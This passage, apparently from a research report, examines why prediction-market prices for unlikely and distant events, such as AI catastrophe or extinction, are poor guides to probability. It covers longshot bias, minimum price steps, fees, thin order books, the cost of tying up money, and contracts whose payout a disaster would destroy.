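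*Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that when all traders share a utility function, the price always equals their average belief only if that function is logarithmic. Gjerstad showed that when beliefs are symmetric, traders who are somewhat less cautious than logarithmic utility implies push the price of a longshot above the average belief, and more cautious traders push it below. The estimates of people's caution that he cites fall on both sides of the logarithmic case, so disagreement could make longshots too expensive or too cheap.

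Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the gap between the market price and traders' average belief is usually within one percentage point when those beliefs span ten points. They reasonably call that small, but the gap is largest near zero, and one point is a third of the price of a 3-cent contract.

### A small bias fitted to Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues combined disagreement with misjudgment to explain why both makers and takers lose on cheap Kalshi contracts. In their model, traders with strong opinions accept an existing offer at once, while those with milder opinions post a better price and risk finding no partner. Takers therefore pay more, and they also pay the fee. Beliefs about each event follow a bell curve, whose average is the true probability *p* pulled a little toward 50%:

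average belief = *p* + *β*(0.5 − *p*).

They chose the values that best reproduced the returns of makers and takers in ten price bands. The model fitted well with a pull of *β* = 0.09, a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points in beliefs, and a 60% chance that someone accepts a posted offer. Many combinations of the last two values fitted about equally well, but *β* stayed between 0.06 and 0.12 in the best 5% of fits. With *β* at zero, the model predicts that makers profit at every price, and most of all on cheap contracts. Real makers lost money on cheap contracts, so within this model disagreement alone cannot explain their returns.

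Bürgi and colleagues call the bias modest, and for most prices it is. In their model, traders give an event with a true chance of 30% an average probability of 31.8%. Near zero, the same formula turns 1% into 5.4% and 0.1% into 4.6%, while the racetrack curve turns 1% into only 1.6%. The two estimates differ more than threefold at 1% because each was fitted mainly to more likely events. The model's bell curve also implies that, for an event with a 1% chance, about three in ten traders would hold a belief below zero. Those traders simply buy NO, so this does little harm to the fit across all prices, but it makes the model a poor guide to correcting a 1-cent price.

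A bias this regular should attract traders who bet against it. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets have been too small to interest professionals, with a median of $8,982 staked per contract, and that few people knew of the pattern. Betting against the bias is also risky. Makers, the traders who post offers for others to accept, earned 2.6% on average on contracts they bought at 50 cents or more, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%.

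### Which explanations survive on Polymarket

Experience seems to reduce the bias but not eliminate it, so beginners' mistakes are probably not the only cause. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted Polymarket accounts into five experience groups, based on their trading over the previous six months and the time since their first trade. All five groups lost money on contracts priced below 10 cents. The least experienced group lost 38% of the money it spent, the next lost 44%, and the other three lost between 21% and 24%, with the most experienced losing 21.6%.

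Trading costs don't explain much either. Both makers and takers lost money on longshots. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) shows that even when nobody systematically misjudges the odds, an equal fee on both sides hurts longshot buyers most, because a one-cent fee adds a lot to a 3-cent price. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated returns before fees, and longshots still lost 5.2% in markets that reported no fee, with each market weighted equally. Weighted by dollars, the loss was 20.8%, though the confidence interval includes zero.

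They also tested whether longshots are overpriced because betting against them ties up too much cash. In some Polymarket events where only one outcome can win, traders can use the same dollar to back bets against several outcomes. If a shortage of cash caused the bias, longshots should be less overpriced in those events. But longshot buyers lost 25.8 cents per dollar there and 9.8 cents elsewhere. The events differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that shared backing makes the bias worse, but it doesn't support the cash explanation.

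Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts that had bought the most longshots over the previous six months, relative to what their other trading would predict. The next month, these accounts made 26.6% of longshot purchases by value. They lost about as much as everyone else (21.96% against 20.33%), so most of the losses do not fall on a small group of habitual longshot buyers. Most traders could still mildly like betting on longshots, or they could be misjudging the odds.

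A general tendency to overweight small probabilities does not easily explain two other findings. First, the bias is absent from Polymarket's sports markets, where it should appear if it comes from how people judge chances. Second, when markets are weighted equally, prices are least accurate in the middle of the range. Contracts at 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, while every one-cent band below 10 cents was accurate to within about half a point, with errors in both directions.

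Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe think the results are consistent with the kind of disagreement Ali described, in which the most willing buyers set the price and are different people in each market. That would explain why habitual buyers do no worse than others. They did not test this explanation, and they can't rule out that sellers know more than buyers.

### Carrying a correction over to AI

A correction learned from sports or elections applies to AI questions only if the same cause is at work in both. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders in Polymarket's weather markets spread their attention over many unlikely temperature ranges while the outcome is still uncertain. That cause doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question about AI catastrophe. A taste for long odds might affect the price of a catastrophe contract, if people enjoy that kind of bet at all, but it gives no reason to lower a survey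 estimate. Overweighting of small probabilities could affect both market prices and survey estimates, but the racetrack and Kalshi results leave the size of the effect very uncertain below 1%.

If disagreement causes the overpayment, the correction depends on how widely opinions differ, and opinions on AI differ greatly. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Leaving aside whether a contract on the survey's question could ever pay out, researchers with equal wealth and logarithmic utility would trade it at 14.4 cents. If each instead staked a fixed budget on the side that looked better to them, the price could be anywhere from about 8 to 37 cents, given only the median and mean. Either way, the price would be higher than the survey's headline figure of 5%, although both would reflect the same opinions.

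## Minimum prices, fees and thin trading near zero

Even if every trader judged a small risk correctly, the rules of an exchange could keep the price from matching it. An exchange accepts only certain prices, and for years the lowest on Kalshi was 1 cent. An event with a one-in-a-million chance and an event with a one-in-200 chance could both trade at 1 cent and appear as 1%, although the second is 5,000 times as likely.

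### How low a price can go

In the Kalshi records that Bürgi and colleagues studied, which end in April 2025, every trade was priced at a whole number of cents from 1 to 99. Kalshi later announced smaller price steps to make prices more accurate for events that are almost certain to happen or not to happen. As of November 2026, Kalshi sets the steps separately for each market. A market can use whole cents throughout or finer steps near the ends, usually below 10 cents and above 90. Polymarket's *Place Orders* lists a similar range of steps, and Polymarket can change a market's step while people are trading.

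| Step near zero | Lowest probability a price can show | Possible on Kalshi | Possible on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10% (1 in 10) | No | Yes |
| 1 cent | 1% (1 in 100) | Yes, and the only step through April 2025 | Yes |
| 0.5 cents | 0.5% (1 in 200) | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 cents | 0.25% (1 in 400) | No | Yes |
| 0.2 cents | 0.2% (1 in 500) | Yes | No |
| 0.1 cents | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | Yes | Yes |
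| 0.01 cents | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Yes | Yes |

A price of 1 cent is therefore the lowest possible in markets where prices move in full cents, while traders in markets with steps of a tenth of a cent could have gone lower but chose not to. Even the finest step is 100 times too large to price a one-in-a-million event.

### Betting against a 1-cent contract

Suppose YES costs 1 cent and a trader thinks the event has a 0.1% chance. To bet against it, the trader buys NO for 99 cents, gaining 1 cent if the event doesn't happen and losing 99 cents if it does. Before fees, the expected gain is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.9 cents. Although the price is ten times the trader's estimate, the expected return is only 0.9%, however long the contract takes to pay out. To expect a profit of $100, the trader would have to spend $11,000 on about 11,100 contracts.

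At the minimum price, traders who think a contract is too expensive can't push its price lower, and their unfilled orders pile up. If everyone thinks the chance is 0.1%, nobody will pay the one-cent minimum for YES, trading stops, and a site that displays the last trade keeps showing the old price.

The waiting orders can still help interpret a displayed figure of 1%. If many people offer to sell YES at 1 cent and nobody bids, traders probably put the chance below 1%. If many people are bidding 1 cent, some of them probably think the contract is worth that much or enjoy the long odds.

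### Fees on very cheap contracts

Kalshi's former taker fee, 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) per contract, came to about 0.07 cents at a price of 1 cent, or 7% of the stake. But Kalshi rounded the total fee on an order up to the next cent, so small orders paid a higher rate. In a fee table that Kalshi filed with its US regulator, 100 contracts at 1 cent cost $1 plus a 7-cent fee, while a single contract cost 1 cent plus a 1-cent fee, or 100% of the stake. With the same rounding, a single NO contract at 99 cents cost $1 including the fee, so its buyer could at best break even.

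For larger orders, this fee has little effect on what can be inferred from the price. A buyer of 100 YES contracts at 1 cent pays 1.07 cents each and profits on average if the chance is above 1.07%. A buyer of 100 NO contracts pays 99.07 cents each and profits on average if the chance is below 0.93%. The fee therefore keeps out only takers who put the chance between 0.93% and 1.07%.

The 7% formula was still in use in February 2026, according to figures from the data vendor 0xinsider that match Kalshi's schedule for that month, but the rounding has changed. Under Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange calculates the fee to a hundredth of a cent and then rounds the customer's balance. It rounds direct members' balances to a hundredth of a cent, so a single 1-cent contract would cost them 1.07 cents at the 7% rate. It rounds other customers' balances to a whole cent, so they would still pay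 2 cents, though they now get rebates if an order goes through in many small pieces and the rounding adds up.

Kalshi's records show that it has also charged makers in some markets since April 2025. The trade news site InGame reports that the fee was initially a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which is a quarter of the stake on a contract priced at 1 cent. Kalshi then replaced it with a formula like the one for takers, at a quarter of the rate.

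Polymarket's taker fee is also a rate multiplied by *P* × (1 − *P*). Since November 20, 2026, Polymarket has set the rate at 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the subject, and charged no fee on geopolitics markets. In markets with a fee, a taker who buys at 1 cent therefore pays about 1% or 5% of the stake.

Flat fees are a much bigger burden near zero. InGame gives the fee at Robinhood, a brokerage app, as 2 cents per contract. That is twice the price of a 1-cent YES contract, but it is a bigger problem for people betting NO. A NO contract at 99 cents would cost $1.01 with the fee and pay at most $1, so Robinhood customers can't make money by holding NO against a 1-cent longshot, even if they are certain the event won't happen. Against a 3-cent longshot, they profit on average only if the event's probability is below 1%.

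Even when traders are right on average, equal fees hurt longshot buyers most, as Whelan showed. In his model, if both sides pay a flat fee *F*, each contract loses about *F* on average. As a share of the total paid, the loss is roughly

*F* / (*π* + *F*),

where *π* is the contract's true chance of paying out. With a 1-cent fee, a contract with a 3% chance loses about 25%, and the opposing contract, with a 97% chance, loses about 1%. Traders whose beliefs are within a cent of the price stay out of the market, and Whelan notes that these are the people with the most accurate beliefs.

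Longshot prices are slightly too low in the model, even though these losses look like favorite-longshot bias. A 1-cent fee makes a cheap contract much riskier relative to its price, so it reduces demand for longshots more than demand for the other side. In Whelan's simulations, a flat 1-cent fee pushed the price of the least likely contracts about 15% below the true probability, while Kalshi's formula pushed it about 3% below. Longshot buyers' losses after fees are therefore a poor reason to lower a probability taken from a market price, and the relevant measure is their losses before fees.

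### Several prices for the same contract

A contract has a highest bid, a lowest offer and a last trade price, and platforms differ in how they use these to display a single price. Kalshi's site showed the last trade price in the 2025 example described earlier. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, or the last trade price if they are more than 10 cents apart.

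Suppose the highest bid for YES is 1 cent, the lowest offer is 9 cents, and the last trade was at 1 cent. Kalshi's method gives 1% and Polymarket's gives 5%. If someone then buys a single contract at 9 cents, Kalshi's method gives 9%. Under the old fee rules, the buyer would have paid 10 cents in total. Polymarket's 10-cent limit is reasonable for contracts around 50 cents, but near zero it allows midpoints several times the highest bid.

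The best prices may be available only for very small trades. In the Kalshi market on April 2025 inflation, a closely watched statistic, traders could buy only $16.80 worth of NO at the best price. The least-traded tenth of the contracts in the sample had an average volume of $1,199. Prices in thin markets can also move a long way in a day. In November 2026, InGame (2026) reported on a Kalshi contract that Louisiana State University would leave its athletic conference before 2027. Its price fell from 35.4 cents to 18.8 cents in a day, with only $19,125 traded in total. News may have caused some of that fall, but with so little trading we can't tell how much.

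A thin market also makes it cheap to hold up a longshot's price. A buyer can bid 3 cents for 1,000 YES contracts with $30. To fill that bid, someone else has to put up $970 for the matching NO contracts. If that person thinks the chance is 0.1%, the expected profit is $29, or about $27 after a 7% taker fee. A professional might not bother to look for such a small profit, so the bid can stand and the market can keep showing about 3%. The buyer could be a manipulator or just one person who sincerely believes the chance is 5%.

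The imbalance grows as the price falls. The seller has to commit about 32 times as much money as the buyer at 3 cents, 49 times as much at 2 cents, and 99 times as much at 1 cent.

In larger markets, the potential profit may be worth a professional's time, even when the return is low. Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books* includes a sample order book from June 2026 for a contract that last traded at 9 cents. It has bids for about 208,000 shares at 3 cents and 140,000 at 2 cents. These bids total about $9,000, and a trader would have to spend about $339,000 on NO shares to fill them. If the trader thinks the chance is 0.1%, the expected profit is about $8,700 before fees, a return of 2.6%. A price of 2 or 3 cents is therefore better evidence of what traders believe when there are large orders on both sides of it.

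### When a floor does no harm

A minimum price distorts the displayed probability only if traders' beliefs are near or below it. The XPT medians show roughly which AI questions this affects. The table lists the permitted price nearest to each forecast, ignoring fees and whether such contracts could ever pay out.

| Median forecast from the XPT | 1-cent steps | 0.1-cent steps | 0.01-cent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
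| AI extinction by 2100, domain experts: 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters: 2.13% | 2% | 2.1% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2100, superforecasters: 0.38% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction by 2050, superforecasters: 0.03% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction by 2030, superforecasters: 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Pricing in whole cents would hardly change the catastrophe forecast, but it would multiply the superforecasters' extinction forecast for 2100 by 2.6. The experts' forecast would then be three times the superforecasters' instead of eight times. The superforecasters' three extinction forecasts would also become identical, although the one for 2100 is 3,800 times the one for 2030. Pricing in tenths of a cent would remove most of the distortion for 2100 but not for the earlier dates.

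A forecasting platform that takes no bets can also set a minimum probability, and the effect depends on how it combines the answers. The five answers used earlier to compare medians and means were 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. If the lowest permitted answer were 1%, the first three people would have to enter 1%. The median would rise from 0.4% to 1%, while the mean would rise only from 6.7% to 7.2%. A minimum of 0.1% would change only the lowest answer, so the median would stay at 0.4%.

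A minimum price can't explain a price that stays well above it. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at around 96 cents, which implies a YES price of about 4 cents. Even if prices could move only in full cents, YES could have fallen to 1 cent. Gebele and Matthes attribute the higher price to the months that NO buyers had to wait to be paid their dollar.

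## How tied-up money raises the price of distant unlikely events

Someone who bets against an unlikely event pays nearly a dollar for a NO contract and gets a dollar back when the contract settles. If that takes years, the money could have earned more in a savings account. People who think YES is too expensive may therefore not buy NO, and the price of YES can stay too high even when they are certain the event won't happen.

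### When betting against an event is worth the wait

Let *r* be the yearly return a trader could get elsewhere and *T* the number of years until the contract pays. A dollar paid then is worth

*D* = e^(−*rT*)

dollars now. A trader who puts the chance at *q* values YES at *qD*, and buys it only if the price *P* is lower. The same trader values NO at (1 − *q*)*D*. Since NO costs 1 − *P*, buying it makes sense only if *P* is above 1 − (1 − *q*)*D*.

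Suppose the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the contract pays in four years, so *D* is 0.852. If the trader puts the chance at 0.5%, they should buy YES only below 0.4 cents and bet against it only above 15.2 cents. They have no reason to trade at any price in between, including 15 cents, which is 30 times their estimate. Even someone who thinks the event is impossible would not bet against it below 14.8 cents.

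The two limits are always 1 − *D* apart, or 14.8 cents here, whatever the trader believes. For a trader who puts the chance at 50%, the limits are 7.4 cents above and below that belief. For the trader who puts it at 0.5%, nearly the whole gap is above the belief. So when the wait is long, a longshot can be heavily overpriced but only slightly underpriced.

The table shows the highest YES price that someone certain of NO would leave alone.

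| Time until the contract pays | Trader needs 2% a year | Trader needs 4% a year | Trader needs 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 1 year | 2.0 cents | 3.9 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 4 years | 7.7 cents | 14.8 cents | 33.0 cents |
| 10 years | 18.1 cents | 33.0 cents | 63.2 cents |

These are upper limits rather than predictions. A price reaches its limit only if enough people want to buy YES, and traders who will accept a lower return start selling YES before the price gets there.

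The limit also falls as the payout gets closer. If an impossible event trades at the limit set by a 4% annual return, YES costs 14.8 cents with four years left, 11.3 cents with three and 7.7 cents with two. Someone looking at a price chart might think the risk was falling, even though no trader's estimate of it had changed.

### How missing sellers change the price

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added waiting time to Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets. Each price then has a no-trade band, a range of beliefs for which neither betting on the event nor betting against it is worth tying up the money. In the notation above, the band runs from 1 − (1 − *P*)/*D* to *P*/*D*. At a price of 10 cents, with four years to wait and a required return of 4% a year, it covers every belief from zero to 11.7%, so someone who thinks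 the event is impossible and someone who thinks it has an 11% chance would both stay out.

Traders can leave without moving the price. In the earlier example, beliefs were spread evenly between zero and 6%, and the price was 5.7 cents. If the contract pays in a year and everyone needs a 4% return, about two-thirds of the traders drop out. But their departure reduces demand from buyers and sellers equally, so the price stays at 5.7 cents.

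The result is different if most people think the event is very unlikely and a few think it quite possible. Suppose 90% of traders put the chance at 1%, 10% put it at 20%, and all have the same budget. If the contract paid out immediately, YES would trade at 10 cents. If it pays out in four years and everyone requires a 4% annual return, the larger group won't bet against the event when YES is below 15.6 cents, while the smaller group will pay up to 17 cents for YES. The price therefore rises to 15.6 cents, although the traders' average estimate is only 2.9%.

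Page and Clemen prove a general version of this, in which a small amount of discounting raises a longshot's price if the price is already above the median belief and beliefs become rarer as you move up past it. They also simulated markets with 10,000 traders each, in which a future dollar was worth either 91 or 83 cents. Prices moved toward 50 cents in all of them, most strongly near zero and one dollar, both when traders cared only about average profit and when they were more cautious.

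Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), reached a similar result by comparing the money at risk on each side. If a contract trades at 3 cents, a buyer who thinks the chance is 5% expects to gain 2 cents on a 3-cent stake, or 67%. A seller who thinks the chance is 1% also expects to gain 2 cents, but has to stake 97 cents, for a return of 2.1%. An account paying 4% a year would return about 17% over four years, so a trade that long would attract the buyer but not the seller.

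Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that traders in Antweiler's model dislike risk and limit their bets, while those in Page and Clemen's model stake everything they have. Even so, the price below which nobody bets against the event is 1 − *D* in both models.

### Distant contracts on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested whether real prices behave this way, using 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction exchange. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted 205 days on average, much longer than most of the Kalshi contracts discussed earlier. For each price, they estimated how often contracts won from trades within 10 cents of it, giving the closest trades the most weight. They drew only ten trades from each group of related markets, so that a presidential election with tens of thousands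 of trades would not dominate the result.

Contracts priced at 20 cents won 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents won 87.4%. In politics the errors were about twice as large: contracts at those prices won 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. Other subjects showed only a slight bias. Prices more than 100 days before expiry were further from the true frequencies than later prices in both political and non-political markets, though the estimates for the early prices are less precise.

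The pattern fits the theory, but ordinary interest rates are too low to explain how large it is in political markets. When a 20-cent contract wins 10.9% of the time, the opposing NO contract costs 80 cents and pays 89.1 cents on average. Political markets in the sample lasted 257 days on average, so even a trader who bought NO on the first day and held it to the end would have earned about 17% a year. Later buyers would have earned a higher annual return.

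A trading test supports the same conclusion. Page and Clemen used the markets that opened before mid-January 2005 to choose a simple rule, which was to buy every contract priced above 50 cents and bet against every contract priced below. In the later markets, the rule earned an average of 9.55% before discounting for the time the money was tied up. A discount rate of 25% a year would have eliminated that gain, so a trader with a discount rate of 4% could have profited.

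The traders who could have corrected the prices may have had better uses for their money. Page and Clemen point out that a trader who makes 2% on each of five consecutive bets earns over 10%, but can't make those bets with money tied up in a single long one. This might also explain why the bias survived even though Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000.

Other causes probably contributed too. People know less about distant events, which may make their forecasts worse. Longshots are also overpriced in contracts that close within days, and Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce that pattern without any cost of waiting. Only the part of the error that grows with the time until a contract closes is evidence that tied-up money raises prices, and that part could have more than one cause.

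### Why Intrade's lowest prices looked accurate

The theory predicts the largest errors near zero and one, but Intrade's prices looked well calibrated there. Page and Clemen doubt that this is good news. If a savings account pays 5%, nobody who only wants to make money should bet against a contract priced below 5 cents with a year or more to run, yet people traded such contracts on Intrade.

Some traders may have needed a lower return than others, but Page and Clemen aren't fully convinced by this, since anyone can earn the going interest rate. They suggest that the remaining traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence a price that others would see. Prices set by such traders could match the frequencies without reflecting careful forecasts.

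Errors near zero also look small on a chart that runs to 100. A 3-cent contract can be overpriced by at most three percentage points, even if the true chance is 0.1% and the price is 30 times too high. And because Page and Clemen's method averages over trades up to 10 cents away, it can't distinguish well between contracts at 1 cent and contracts at 4 cents. Their finding is therefore compatible with large relative errors in the prices that matter for AI catastrophe.

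The fitted results don't extend to longer waits either. When Maresca applied Page and Clemen's curve to events two years away with a 5% chance of happening, it gave errors of more than 30 percentage points, which Maresca rightly considers implausible.

### Measuring the settlement discount on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from doubt about the outcome. They used Polymarket contracts that traders treated as nearly certain, in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days and the price didn't later reverse sharply. For each number of days until settlement, they took the highest prices, assuming these reflected the least doubt, and treated the gap between these prices and a dollar as the settlement discount.

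The discount averaged 3.06% a year when measured from the very highest prices, and 4.36% and 6.89% under two slightly less strict definitions of "highest". The lower figures are safer estimates, because any real doubt traders still have about the outcome also lowers the price and makes the discount look larger than it is.

Gebele and Matthes then tested how much of the error in prices the discount could explain, using 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more from 4,273 markets. Before any correction, these contracts were underpriced by about 6 cents more for each additional year they had to run. Correcting for the discount reduced that yearly increase by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on which of the three estimates they used. The reductions were slightly larger when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to others, so the result does not come merely from estimating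 and testing the discount on the same data.

Some of the original slope may still come from how the markets were selected, rather than from waiting or bad forecasts. Dropping markets with sharp reversals removes some cases in which the near-certain side lost, which makes favorites look more underpriced than they were. Contracts with longer to run have more time to reverse, so this bias could be larger for them.

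For a longshot, the correction has to start from the NO side. YES and NO sum to a dollar, so a discount of 4 cents on NO adds 4 cents to YES. The corrected probability is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)/*D*.

Suppose YES costs 4 cents and the contract has a year left. The corrected probability is 1.1% with the 3.06% discount and slightly below zero with the 4.36% discount, so in the second case the wait for payment alone could account for the entire price. Dividing the YES price by *D* instead would wrongly raise the estimate from 4% to about 4.2%.

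The design of a market also affects the discount. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and a trader holds NO on A and B. At least one of those contracts must pay, so Polymarket can release a dollar immediately and leave the trader with YES on C. Only a small part of the money stays tied up. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in such events traded closer to a dollar, and more so when the event had more outcomes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers lost more in these events, but the two findings don't conflict, because bettors may overpay for other reasons. Polymarket can't release money this way for a stand-alone question about an AI catastrophe, since there are no other outcomes to combine.

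### Who buys YES on the Second Coming?

The Polymarket contract on the return of Jesus Christ in 2025 is the clearest example of a price that few people would read as a true probability. Buying NO at 96 cents would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year. Gebele and Matthes see the same kind of discount in contracts on whether the Earth is flat and whether US inflation would reach 10.1% in 2025.

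The wait explains why so few people bet against YES, but not why anyone paid 4 cents for it. Some buyers may have believed in the event or found the bet funny. Others may have hoped the market would wrongly resolve to YES and pay them a dollar a share, since Polymarket relies on an outside system in which people propose an outcome and token holders vote on disputes.

Polymarket's incentives could also have helped raise the price. Its *Liquidity Rewards* describes payments to traders who leave orders waiting on both sides of a market, close to the midpoint. A trader might bid for YES to collect these payments without believing the event will happen.

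The buyers may instead have been betting that other traders would later need cash. Suppose a major election is coming and traders want money to bet on it. Those who hold NO on the Second Coming may sell it at a loss to free their cash, which raises the price of YES. Anyone who bought YES early can then sell at a profit, even if the Second Coming never happens.

With nine months left, a trader who needs a return of 4% a year won't bet against an impossible event if YES costs less than 3 cents. Three months later, that limit has fallen to 2 cents, but if the election raises the return traders need to 10%, it is 4.9 cents. Someone who makes this bet by buying YES at 3 cents and selling at the limit three months later loses a third of the money if the required return stays at 4%, and gains nearly two-thirds if it rises to 10%.

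A fixed yearly discount would also make the price of NO rise steadily toward a dollar. At 96 cents, NO earns 4.2% over a year, but if it still costs 96 cents with six months left, it earns about 8.5% a year. NO stayed near 96 cents for months, so either traders began to require higher returns or something else kept YES expensive. This is good evidence that a price of a few cents can be almost uninformative about an event, but it doesn't show that the wait for payout was the only cause of that price.

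### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can pay interest on tied-up money that would otherwise earn nothing. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions, with positions valued at their last traded prices. To qualify, customers must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. The rate can change at any time, and it has fallen from 4.05% since Kalshi introduced the scheme in October 2024.

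Polymarket pays a variable reward of 4% a year, but only in markets it selects. In March 2026, its list contained 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and none about AI. The 4% reward was still in Polymarket's documentation in May.

How much tied-up money raises the price depends on the difference between the return traders need and the interest they receive. A trader who needs 4% a year and receives 3.5% would bet against an impossible event four years away at any price above about 2 cents, compared with 14.8 cents without interest. For a trader who could earn 10% in the stock market, the same interest lowers this threshold only from 33 cents to about 23. Antweiler proposed a more complete remedy, in which the exchange invests traders' money in a diversified portfolio that suits their attitudes to risk.

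Some evidence suggests that paying interest on tied-up money reduces the distortion. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts usually traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and that the discount grew less with the time left until resolution. But the two exchanges have different customers, fees and subjects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of interest.

Paying interest on only some markets could make prices in the others less accurate. In a market that pays 4% interest, a trader can hold equal amounts of YES and NO and collect the interest without any risk on the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that this trader may then want a return above 4% before betting in a market that pays no interest. They don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

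### A test with simulated traders

Few long contracts have settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so Maresca tested this remedy in simulated markets. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 each, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Maresca instructed half of them to tolerate high risk and half to tolerate medium risk. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%. Each trader learned the result of 200 random draws made with that probability, which gave them good but slightly different estimates.

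The traders had ten rounds to buy and sell. Afterwards, they could put leftover cash into a safe investment or a riskier one. In half the markets, the event was four days away and these investments earned almost nothing. In the other half, the event was two years away, and over that period the safe investment paid 8% and the riskier one paid 20% on average. Maresca ran each version 100 times with interest on open positions and 100 times without.

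| | Average distance of the final price from the true chance | Share of wealth in the market at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

The longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points. With interest, the increase was only 0.12 points, so interest removed about 83% of the effect. That percentage is uncertain because it compares two small differences. With midpoint prices instead of last trades, the longer wait added 0.40 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

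The effect on participation was much larger. When traders earned no interest, they kept most of their wealth out of the two-year markets, as the theory predicts. Maresca suggests that participation may matter more than accuracy, since a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

The small pricing error is harder to reconcile with the theory. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to match the simulation, and the extended model predicted that an event with a 5% chance would trade at 11.5 cents, about 6.5 cents too high. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem.

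The simulated traders, however, gave little weight to the return they were giving up. If the chance is 5%, buying NO beats a guaranteed 8% return only when NO costs less than 88 cents, and so YES more than 12 cents. Final prices were usually much closer to the true probability than that. Each pair of YES and NO contracts cost a dollar and paid a dollar two years later, when the safe investment would have paid $1.08. Because their beliefs were so similar, the traders should mostly have refused to hold either side. People with their own savings at stake might be less willing to give up the safe return.

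Maresca also measures how far prices were from the truth in either direction, whereas the theory predicts a push toward 50 cents. A 0.72-point increase in the distance from the truth therefore isn't quite the same as a 0.72-point push toward 50 cents.

In the comparison with Intrade, Maresca gives Page and Clemen's estimates as 4.7 to 10.9 points, but the upper figure should be 9.1, because 10.9% is how often political contracts priced at 20 cents won. Both estimates pool contracts regardless of how long they had left to run, and they apply to contracts priced at 20 cents, not to events with a 5% chance. They also include overpricing from every other cause, so they overstate the effect of waiting alone.

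Gebele and Matthes's figures are probably the best guide to a real exchange that pays no interest. Over two years, discounts of 3.06% and 4.36% a year would add about 6 and 8 cents to the price of an impossible event. These increases are close to the prediction from Antweiler's model and around ten times the simulated effect. They assume that the yearly discount holds over two years, but more than 90% of the daily prices in Gebele and Matthes's main calibration test came from the last 180 days before settlement.

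### Reading a low price on a distant event

If a contract trades at 3 cents, the wait for its payout can account for at most 3 cents of the price. If the contract runs for four more years and earns no interest, people who buy NO at 97 cents and hold it to the end will make less than 0.8% a year, even if they are certain to win. Some of them must be willing to accept this low return or hope to sell early. The price is therefore lower than we would expect from the theory, but that doesn't make it accurate.

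For traders who need 4% a year, the no-trade band at that price runs from zero to 3.5%. The XPT's superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and its AI experts at 3%. Both estimates fall within the band. Traders who agreed with either group would neither buy nor sell the contract, so the price could not show which group they agreed with. Forecasting platforms and surveys don't have this problem, because giving them a probability ties up no money.

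A low price on a distant event is therefore some evidence that traders don't think the chance is much higher, since they could profit by buying YES if they did, but it is very little evidence about whether they think the chance is much lower. Even the first inference depends on buyers expecting to be paid if the event happens, and they may not expect that if the event is a catastrophe that would void the contract.

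## Why markets misprice disasters that would destroy the payout

A large enough disaster, unlike an election, might destroy the exchange, the banks or the bettors, so a bet on it can win without anyone collecting the payout. Even if the money arrives, it may be worth much more or much less to someone living through the aftermath.

### What the buyer of a disaster contract is paying for

Let *p* be the probability of the event and *s* the chance that a usable payout arrives if it happens. Let *m* be the worth of a dollar in that world relative to a dollar now, and *D* the discount for waiting, from the previous section. A trader who plans to hold YES to the end should pay at most

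*p* × *s* × *m* × *D*.

For an election next month, *s*, *m* and *D* are all close to one, and the formula reduces to *p*. For extinction, *s* is zero, so holding YES is worth nothing whether *p* is 0.001% or 50%. Someone might still buy it hoping to sell when people become more frightened, but the next buyer would also gain nothing by holding it.

The NO side doesn't supply the missing information. Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction this year at 30%. A NO contract pays them a dollar if people survive, and a dollar in the bank is also useful only if people survive. The trader should therefore treat NO like a savings deposit, just as someone who thinks extinction is impossible would. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows more generally that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about worlds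 in which money still has value. A contract on extinction could trade at 3 cents because traders have to wait for the payout or because some people enjoy the bet, but the price would contain almost no information about *p*.

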